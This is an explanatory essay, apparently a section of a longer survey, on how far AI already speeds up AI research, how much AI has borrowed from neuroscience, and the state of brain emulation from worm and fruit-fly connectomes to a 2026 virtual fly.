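Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It admits that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks this is somewhat too high as well. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, also doubts such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of one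 of Anthropic's risk reports. It has found that people are not well calibrated on questions of this kind.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or above, where AL3 means Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. None is at AL5, where, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI would find a problem, work out a solution, and develop, test and deploy it on its own.

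Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. The company was measuring its own product, so it could easily have rated it too generously. The rise from February to August is better evidence than either figure alone, if the ratings were equally generous in both months.

The 26 percent figure also doesn't translate directly into faster progress. Suppose the index measured shares of the staff's time, people now spent no time on that 26 percent, and they did everything else at their old speed. They would get 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much done. Claude's help with the other tasks would raise this figure, and the time people spend supervising Claude would lower it.

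OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in the same month that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organization worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* observes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

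How often people have to step in is more informative. Over six months, OpenAI's staff intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, counting only the tasks that succeeded. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Its researchers are running more experiments than ever, but they also have many more computers than in 2025, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to the agents.

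Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared their answers with what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 percent.

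These were all moments when the researcher had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds were equally common, a model that scored 64 percent on the first and 20 percent on the second would make the better suggestion about 42 percent of the time overall. It would be useful as a second opinion, but researchers who always followed its advice would end up worse off.

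### Research questions without a score

Princeton's Peter Kirgis and Sayash Kapoor led a harder test of the same ability, which they and their colleagues describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model differs from what it was prepared for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The two papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

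The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. Kirgis et al. had asked colleagues for predictions, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents needed a person to fix only one fault, a bug in the software they ran on.

The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' first ones, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind would. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent spent even half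 of its model budget.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticized. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't start again with a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers, just as automatic checks have helped models learn mathematics and programming. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally reliable.

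Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result, so the failures were not limited to one model. Stronger models have come out since, and these results may soon be out of date.

These failures are consistent with the success of the agents that scored 97 percent. Those agents could measure their progress with a number, while the agents in this test had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an idea. The assumption that AI design needs only some human abilities looks most doubtful for these decisions.

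How much this matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from researchers making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, while ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. If so, agents with poor judgment can do most of the work while people choose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' research is open-ended like their two questions. Even on Anthropic's view, people can become the bottleneck. This has already happened in code review, where Anthropic's engineers can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

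### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends partly on how the term is defined. Cunningham and one of his co-authors point out in a METR note (2026) that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to better AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves without people. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent gain would meet the loosest definition, but nothing Anthropic or OpenAI has reported shows AI improving without people.

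It is more useful to ask how strong the feedback is, which the gain ratio was meant to measure. Cunningham and his co-author roughly estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. It seems to be getting stronger, but it would have to become about two-thirds stronger to reach the threshold. They call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure of the link from more capable models to faster discovery of better algorithms, which is Yudkowsky's *a* in modern form. They list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

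AI progress could accelerate substantially before AI research is fully automated. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR objected that the argument had overlooked this possibility. As in the worked example with engineers, an AI that would stall on its own can still speed up its builders, as long as they supply the ideas and judgment it lacks.

### A loop through whole companies

The evidence supports a limited form of premise 4. Systems that fall well short of people in some respects do speed up AI research, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could improve its own tools though it was far from human-equivalent. But these systems got most of their general ability from learning on human text, before they improved anything, whereas Yudkowsky imagined starting with a small, hand-designed mind.

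People and agents improve the code, data and methods, then train a new model to replace the old one. This also looks quite different from one program rewriting itself, because the old model doesn't become more intelligent by helping to build the new one. No AI understands its own weights well enough to redesign them, but the agents don't have to, because training finds the new weights. However, having to train a new model makes each full round slow and expensive.

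AI research uses many models at once, so stopping one need not stop the research. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model because of signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the computing power used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59 percent. OpenAI's researchers moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

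## Borrowing principles from neuroscience

The AI systems that now help build other AI systems are neural networks, and the first people to describe artificial neurons, in the 1940s, were trying to explain the brain. According to premise 3, the builders of a human-equivalent AI need not invent everything, because they can borrow from the brain. The least demanding way to do this is to write new code that uses an idea about how the brain computes. This requires no map of the brain's connections, and the program can otherwise be quite unlike a brain.

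Almost any program resembles the brain in some way, so a resemblance doesn't show that neuroscience helped. We also need to know whether the programmers got the shared feature from the brain, and whether their program would work just as well without it.

### Bostrom's case for a few simple principles

Bostrom wanted programmers to copy the brain's learning rules and its initial structure. The system would also need plenty of sensory input, which he thought cameras, microphones and robot limbs could supply.

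He guessed that the brain uses very few learning rules, perhaps only two or three. One candidate was Hebbian learning, in which a connection gets stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. In its simplest form, the change in the connection's weight is

Δw = η × x × y

where x and y are the activities of the two neurons and η sets the speed of learning. The rule needs no teacher, since it uses only what the two neurons are doing. Bostrom conceded that nobody had explained how Hebbian learning alone could produce everything people learn, so he expected the brain to use rewards too, and maybe other rules that nobody had discovered.

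His evidence for a simple initial structure came mostly from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where most high-level thinking happens. In newborn ferrets, experimenters sent signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species. This would be surprising if every region needed its own complicated inborn design.

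But whales and dolphins have bigger cortices than people do, and they have no abstract language. Bostrom replied that the difference might come down to a few basic parameters, because human intelligence evolved too quickly to have gained much detailed content. *Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026) proposes instead that rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans have different architectures for producing and spreading feedback signals, and that no adjustment of parameters turns one into another. If so, the human architecture might still be a principle that programmers could borrow, but someone would have to identify it first, and that would be harder than finding a few parameters.

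The ferret experiments also don't show which learning rule the cortex uses. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay defending a view much like Bostrom's, reports that many different learning algorithms develop the same features as the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data. The essay presents this as proof that the cortex runs a single learning algorithm, but it seems to me better evidence that programmers can do without the brain's own rule.

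### Vision, replay and reward

The clearest case of borrowing is the convolutional network, which made computers good at recognizing pictures. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, fired when an edge at a particular angle appeared in a particular place. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to the same edge anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell gets its input from several simple cells.

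In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a program called the Neocognitron. One layer detects a small pattern at every position in the picture, and the next combines neighboring results so that a slight shift in the pattern doesn't change the output. Suppose a row of pixels has brightnesses 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, and a detector subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The results are 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, so the detector responds only at the edge. If the next layer takes the largest of several neighboring results, it still gets 7 when the edge moves by a pixel. Further pairs of layers can find corners, shapes and eventually faces.

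Fukushima took the idea directly from Hubel and Wiesel, and it is a large part of why the method works. But some of the method came from elsewhere. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, which greatly reduces how much it has to learn, and distant neurons in a brain have no known way to share weights. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun trained similar networks with backpropagation, an algorithm with no clear counterpart in the brain, instead of Fukushima's learning rule. In 2012 a large network of this kind won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up.

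Experience replay's origin in neuroscience is more doubtful. A program that learns a video game only from its latest moves encounters thousands of nearly identical situations in a row and tends to forget the others. With experience replay, the program stores its past moves and their results and trains repeatedly on random samples of them. DeepMind used the technique in 2015 in a program that learned dozens of Atari games. When the team switched replay off, the program's score at Breakout fell from about 317 to about 10.

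DeepMind's team called experience replay biologically inspired. The hippocampus, a brain structure that people need to form new memories, seems to do something similar. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while it explored tended to fire together again while it slept. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had published experience replay two years earlier, reasoning that it is wasteful to throw away experience after one use. Theories of the hippocampus may have encouraged DeepMind to use the technique, but Lin apparently thought of it without them.

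With temporal-difference learning, the idea traveled mostly in the other direction. The method trains a program to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the next one. Leaving out a factor that discounts distant rewards, the error at each moment is

δ = r + V(new) − V(old)

where r is the reward that has just arrived, V(old) is the future reward the program was predicting a moment ago, and V(new) is what it predicts from now on. The program then adjusts the old prediction to make the error smaller.

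Suppose a light comes on and juice worth 1 follows. At first the light predicts nothing, so the error is 1 when the juice arrives. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now occurs when the light comes on. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1 at the time it was expected.

Richard Sutton published the general method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988, drawing on psychologists' models of how animals learn and on an old checkers program. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro used it to train a very strong backgammon program. Neuroscientists noticed only later that its prediction errors matched Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys. Dopamine neurons fired at first in response to unexpected juice, later in response to the signal that predicted it, and went quiet when the expected juice did not come.

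Neuroscience gave AI researchers a reason to keep working on this algorithm, although it did not supply the algorithm itself. In a 2017 paper, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and three colleagues called this kind of help "validation". If the brain uses a method, that method can probably be part of a generally intelligent system and may be worth pursuing even when early results are poor.

### Backpropagation and the transformer

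Today's language models depend on two inventions that owe little to what is known about the brain. One is backpropagation. The network produces an answer, and the program measures how wrong it is, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. In a brain, this would seem to require sending each connection a signal about its own contribution to the error, and neuroscientists disagree about whether or how brains do anything equivalent.

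In 1998 Bostrom raised two further objections to backpropagation. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Programmers have since used it to set GPT-3's 175 billion weights. Backpropagation also requires a measure of how wrong each output is, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few specialized tasks. Language models get it from ordinary text, because each predicted word can be compared with the word that actually comes next.

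Bostrom's guess that the necessary principles would be known by about 2012 seems more accurate than his description of them. The image-recognition victory came that year, but the winners used the learning rule he had called biologically unrealistic. He was closer to the truth about the general recipe of a few learning rules, a fairly simple initial structure and a great deal of input.

The other invention is the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017 as a system for translation. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is, then uses these scores to take a weighted average of the information about those words. The researchers called this "attention", but they were not modeling human attention. They wanted a network that could process all the words of a training sentence at once, which makes much better use of parallel chips. So they removed recurrence,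 the loops that feed a network's activity back into itself, even though the brain is full of such loops.

In *Brain vs. Machine*, the Cambridge physiologist Dennis Bray thinks that even methods with biological names have only a "purely superficial" resemblance to biology. A synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, and he finds it fatuous to represent one with a single line of code. His objection is serious for anyone trying to reproduce a brain, but someone who only wants a useful principle can leave the proteins out, as Fukushima did. Despite his objection, Bray expected machines to match human performance at any specified intellectual task, apart from sentience, within a decade.

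### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

It takes an experiment to find out whether an idea borrowed from neuroscience helps an AI system, because the idea's history shows only where it came from. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a good example because other researchers tested its components. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, based it on three features of the brain: higher areas build on the work of lower ones, they operate more slowly, and signals loop back so that the brain can refine its first answer.

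HRM has two small networks, each of which keeps updating a set of numbers called its state. The fast network updates its state several times while the slow network's state stays fixed. Then the slow network uses the result to update its own state once. After a few of these cycles, the program reads an answer from the slow network's state. An outer loop feeds both states back in and starts again, up to 16 times. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass through the outer loop.

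With only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples for each kind of task, HRM scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 percent, and an ordinary transformer the same size as HRM scored 21 percent, which made the brain-inspired design look very good.

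Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent ways a network's activity varies. In mice, this measure is about 2.25 times as high in the higher areas of the cortex as in the lower ones. In HRM, the slow network scored about 90 and the fast one about 30, a ratio of nearly 3. The two scores were almost equal before training, so HRM learned the difference. Wang and colleagues call the two ratios a close match, though HRM's is about a third higher. They admit that the evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the difference helps HRM to reason.

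The organization behind the puzzles then ran its own tests, which it describes in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32 percent, which the testers still considered impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2 percent. They then changed one part of the system at a time:

- Replacing the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, while keeping the outer loop, cost only about 5 percentage points. Some of that gap may be due to HRM's using more computing power.
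- Allowing a second pass through the outer loop during training added 13 points, and allowing eight passes doubled the score.
- Training only on examples from the puzzles in the test, without 560 other puzzles, lowered the score from 41 to 31 percent.

The transformer in the original comparison scored badly mainly because it lacked the outer loop, not because it lacked a hierarchy. The loop does resemble feedback in the brain, and Wang and colleagues list recurrence as one of their three principles. But programmers hardly need neuroscience to think of having a program check its answer and try again, and ARC Prize notes that the loop is similar to the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that already combined repeated refinement with a way of deciding when to stop.

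Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and dropped the biological rationale altogether. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has one network with two layers in place of HRM's two networks with four layers each. It still keeps two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau explains them without the brain. One holds the current answer and the other holds the working. These are the percentages of puzzles that each model solved:

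| | Ordinary transformer | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0 | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Large mazes | 0.0 | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| Very hard sudoku | 0.0 | 55.0 | 74.7 |

A version of TRM with a simpler kind of layer solved 87.4 percent of the sudokus, and Jolicoeur-Martineau used it to test the parts of the design. Going back to two separate networks lowered the score to 82.4 percent. Restoring HRM's training shortcut, which runs backpropagation through only the last step of each network, lowered it the most, to 56.5 percent, hardly better than HRM's score. Wang and colleagues had defended this shortcut partly because it was more biologically plausible, so the most valuable change made the learning rule less like the brain's.

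One of HRM's principles may have survived, though. TRM did much worse with a single state, scoring 71.9 percent on the sudokus, and also worse with seven. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, got a single state to work by making some of its numbers change quickly and others slowly. The update is

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network's output

where a is 1 for the fastest numbers and only 1/49 for the slowest in the sudoku model. The program reads its answer from the slower half. This model beat TRM's published score on ARC-AGI-1 by 5.4 points, and on sudoku it beat a retrained TRM by 3.8. Glass and colleagues think that the slow part helps by making it harder for the network to memorize its training puzzles. So working at several speeds, as the brain does, may really be useful, even if a separate planner and worker are not.

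The planner and worker may not exist in HRM. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, interfered with each state in turn while HRM solved puzzles. The slow state held the developing solution in sudoku, but in mazes the fast state held most of the route until the final step. A looping transformer with a single state also did slightly better than HRM on the sudokus, while networks without such a loop hardly improved.

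All these models are specialists. HRM and TRM receive a label for each ARC puzzle and must learn during training which rule goes with it. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM solved nothing when the experimenters replaced the correct label with a blank or random one. These models' scores were also not the best at the time. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, the language model Grok 4 scored 66.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and 79.6 percent with software built around it for these puzzles.

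### Does AI need more neuroscience?

In 2023 Zador and more than twenty colleagues, including LeCun, called for much more research that combines neuroscience with AI. They pointed out that animals handle the physical world far better than machines do, and use very little energy. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to match a real one; an artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. They thought most of the machinery behind human intelligence is much older than language, and that studying how animals use it would help AI.

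Eliasmith had made a similar bet in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* in 2015. He was not convinced by the opposing view that ordinary backpropagation on a large enough computer is all that complex perception needs, and he expected brain-like methods to distinguish the new AI from the old. Since then, the opposing view has done much better for language and mathematics. The transformer was an important new idea, but it did not come from the brain, and most of the later progress came from making transformers larger and training them on more data and with better methods.

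The best-known statement of the opposing view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Sutton, the inventor of temporal-difference learning. He argued that researchers repeatedly get quick improvements by building their ideas about thinking into programs, but that general methods of search and learning later do better because they make better use of growing computing power. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. But he allowed that the winning vision systems still used convolution, which suggests that principles that help a network learn may stay useful longer than those that build in specific knowledge.

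Even convolution matters less when there is enough data. In 2020 a team at Google cut pictures into small patches and gave them to a nearly ordinary transformer. With about a million training pictures, it did slightly worse than good convolutional networks, but with 300 million it did better. The transformer could learn from the data what convolutional networks had built in. This suggests that principles from the brain help most when data is scarce or expensive. HRM and TRM fit this pattern, since they learned from about a thousand examples. Zador's animals fit it too, because a robot can't download a lifetime of experience in a physical task like building dams.

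HRM's makers disagree that their method is only for small problems. In May 2026 they released HRM-Text, a language model with a billion weights and the same arrangement of fast and slow networks. Sapient Intelligence (2026), the company behind it, says training took one day and cost about $1,000. The model learned from 40 billion tokens, or pieces of words, while comparable models use 4 to 36 trillion. The Indian Express' *What is HRM-Text, a new frontier-level AI model built from scratch* quotes the company's chief executive, Guan Wang, who blames the industry's reliance on ever larger models on a "scaling addiction".

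The company reports that HRM-Text scored 60.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which GPT-4 had scored about 86 percent in 2023. That is a good result for the price, but it is not an improvement to a leading system. It is also hard to credit to the brain-inspired design. *HRM-Text* (2026) explains that the team designed the network together with a new training objective and trained the model on questions with answers instead of raw text, so the low cost could come from any of these changes. *Mimir* (2026), which presents a model built on the same design, classifies that design as a looped transformer, a family that also includes models with no brain-inspired hierarchy.

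The dispute is partly about which abilities AI still lacks. In 2025 GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Bostrom noted that people who lose the hippocampus can no longer learn new facts, even though the cortex is highly adaptable. According to one influential theory, the hippocampus records events quickly and then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so does not overwrite existing knowledge. Programmers could try the same division of labor in a language model. To find out whether the brain's arrangement caused any improvement, they would need to compare it with a plain memory of the same size, much as ARC Prize did with HRM's hierarchy.

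## Copying the brain's circuits into code

To borrow a principle from the brain, programmers first have to work out what the principle is. If there is no short list of principles to find, as Bostrom feared, engineers might still be able to copy the wiring of part of the brain into a program without knowing why it works, just as a person can copy out a page in a language they can't read.

*Frequently Asked Questions*, from The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors made their own AI forecasts, called copying the brain's circuits into code "neuromorphic AI". The programmers would "simply copy features of human neurobiology" and would not have to understand the resulting program in detail. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, one participant compared this to stealing a technology instead of designing it, since a thief with better lock-picking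 tools gets nothing until the lock opens and then gets everything at once.

Not all AI researchers have found this promising. The same discussion cites a survey on which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. Among participants at conferences on general AI, 46 percent chose copying a whole brain, while nobody did in a group drawn from the 100 most-cited AI researchers.

Engineers could simulate a piece of brain, in Rapaport's sense, by recording its input and output signals and fitting a program to them. They could instead emulate it by mapping its neurons and connections and reproducing those in code. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably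 make one up, whereas a faithful copy of the writer's brain would have the memory.

### The hippocampal prosthesis

Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, tried to copy what part of the hippocampus does. Signals pass through the hippocampus in stages, including one from a region called CA3 to a region called CA1. In the early 2000s his team kept slices of rat hippocampus alive in a dish, stimulated them with varied patterns of electrical pulses and recorded the responses. They then built a chip that responded to the same pulses in much the same way.

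For living brains, the team used a model that predicts when each CA1 neuron will fire. At every moment it calculates

w = u(recent CA3 spikes) + a(the neuron's own recent spikes) + noise

and the model neuron fires if w is above a threshold. A spike is a single firing of a neuron. The function u adds up the effects of the incoming spikes, with extra terms for pairs of spikes, because two spikes close together can have a different effect from the same two far apart. To fit the model, the team looked for the values that made the recorded firing most probable. They did not need to know what any of the spikes meant.

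In 2018 Robert Hampson of Wake Forest, Berger and their colleagues reported a test on people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded CA3 and CA1 neurons during the task and fitted a model for each patient. They used the model to work out the CA1 firing that went with correct answers, then delivered that pattern to CA1 as electrical pulses while the patient looked at a new picture. The patients' short-term memory improved by 37 percent. In a later test, which mixed pictures from the task with unfamiliar ones, they did 35 percent better on the pictures they had seen with stimulation.

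The results are impressive for a model that nobody had to interpret, although the group was small. But the device helped a working hippocampus rather than replacing one. It modeled one stage of the process through a few electrodes, which can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons there. The model also did not change after the team fitted it, while a real hippocampus changes its connections as it learns.

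Early popular accounts claimed much more. Bats (2005), in *Singularity FAQ for Dummies*, wrote that "a chip to replace a rat-hippocampus already exists" and concluded that a chip could surely replace a single neuron too. At that time, the chip had replaced part of a circuit in slices of tissue, and no living rat was using one for memory.

Researchers can now copy input and output on a much larger scale. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a neural network trained on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. It predicts how individual neurons will respond to movies the mice have not yet seen. The network copies the visual cortex's responses to movies well, but it does not include what the rest of the brain does with those responses.

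### How to emulate a whole brain

Whole brain emulation is the most ambitious way to copy structure. It means writing a program that reproduces a particular brain's working by simulating its parts and their connections. If the copy were good enough, it would be human-equivalent because the original was human, and nobody would need a theory of intelligence. The procedure would go roughly like this:

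1. After death, technicians preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place.
2. A machine cuts it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick, and electron microscopes photograph every slice.
3. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses. People correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
4. Researchers assign properties to the neurons and synapses, such as how easily a neuron fires and whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron.
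5. A computer runs the model.
6. Researchers check it against the neural activity and behavior of real animals, including animals in which they have switched particular neurons off.

Step 4 is especially difficult because electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very few of the molecules that determine how the cells behave. Recordings from the living brain can fill in some of the missing values. But very different values can produce similar activity, so a model may match the recordings even if its values are wrong.

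Researchers also have to choose how much detail to include. A common simple choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which has a single voltage V:

τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input

Signals from other neurons push V up or down, and V drifts back to its resting value at a speed set by τ. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. This model ignores the neuron's shape and nearly all its chemistry. The physicist Richard Jones argues that an emulation would have to simulate the brain at the level of molecules, which he considers infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can show how much detail is necessary.

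### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious animal to start with because it has only 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome, or wiring map, in 1986 after about 15 years of work. Their computer wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons with colored pens on printed photographs. The map combined pieces of several worms and had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical connections and 2,000 connections to muscles.

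Forty years later, no program reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a project that volunteers and scientists began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but it has not reproduced the worm's ability to learn or find food and comfortable temperatures. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, can zigzag towards an attractive chemical. It models 136 neurons in detail, fewer than half of the worm's total. Its makers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

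One reason is that a connectome leaves out a lot. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched the others, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not travel as the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they don't touch. These include neuropeptides, small proteins of which the worm makes more than 300. Zanichelli and colleagues say no simulation of the worm includes them.

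Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Many details of the wiring therefore can't matter much, but nobody knows which ones.

The worm shows that a connectome is not enough by itself. It is weaker evidence that emulation can't work, because for most of those forty years researchers could not record many of the worm's neurons at once. The field is also tiny, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

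### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. AI did most of the tracing, and correcting it took 33 person-years. FlyWire needed 19 minutes of human work per neuron, compared with 11.2 hours for an earlier team.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a model of the whole brain with hardly any fitting. They used integrate-and-fire neurons, and gave each connection a strength of

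W × (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1)

where the sign depends on whether the first neuron probably excites or inhibits others. W is the same for the entire brain, and it was the only number they fitted. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron called MN9, which helps extend the fly's mouthparts, fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

The researchers then used the model to predict how activating or silencing other neurons would affect feeding and grooming. Of the 164 predictions they could compare with experiments on real flies, 91 percent were right. One new finding was that a little-understood type of taste neuron discourages feeding.

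This is the best evidence so far that people can learn what a circuit does by copying its wiring. But the model fly has no hunger and can't learn, and its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them. Feeding and grooming are also among the fly's better-understood behaviors, with fairly direct routes from sensation to movement.

Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, relied more on knowing what their circuit was for. They modeled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, using the connectome to fix which neurons connect and setting the unknown connection strengths by training the model to detect motion in film clips. The model's neurons developed known properties of the real ones, such as responding to movement in a particular direction, and the model depended heavily on the correct wiring. The method works well, but it requires some understanding of the circuit, since the team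 had to know that it detects motion.

### A simulated fly in 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks around looking for banana, stops to clean itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's announcement. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that the "emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" were driving the behavior.

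Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Shiu now works at Eon, where the team connected his brain model to Lappalainen's visual model and to NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of the fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body senses into activity in the brain model's sensory neurons, calculates the brain's response, and uses a few of its output neurons to control the body.

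Much of the behavior comes from other parts of the program:

- Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The brain model mainly affects speed and direction.
- The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. They use only a few, while a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from the brain.
- The visual model has so little influence on behavior that Eon calls its activity "decorative".

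The virtual fly eats when the neuron MN9 is active. Shiu and colleagues had used the same neuron to set W, so the brain model was already tuned to activate it at the taste of sugar. The fly's eating is therefore a weak test of the wiring.

Carboncopies argues that the body model contains the "intelligence" of locomotion and would turn even a noisy signal from the brain into a step. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment that supports this kind of criticism. Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues connected the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's legs into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked realistically.

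The experiment is not an exact parallel. According to The Transmitter, Eon also joined the parts of its system using deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Eon itself describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. But in both cases the realistic walking comes from training on how flies walk, so it isn't evidence that the brain model is accurate.

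Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests comparing the connectome with a randomly connected network. If the random network also made the fly clean itself when dusty and stop at food, the real wiring would have contributed nothing to those choices. It probably does contribute something, because the brain model had made correct predictions about grooming and feeding before it had a body. The video adds little to that earlier evidence. Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say that this is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

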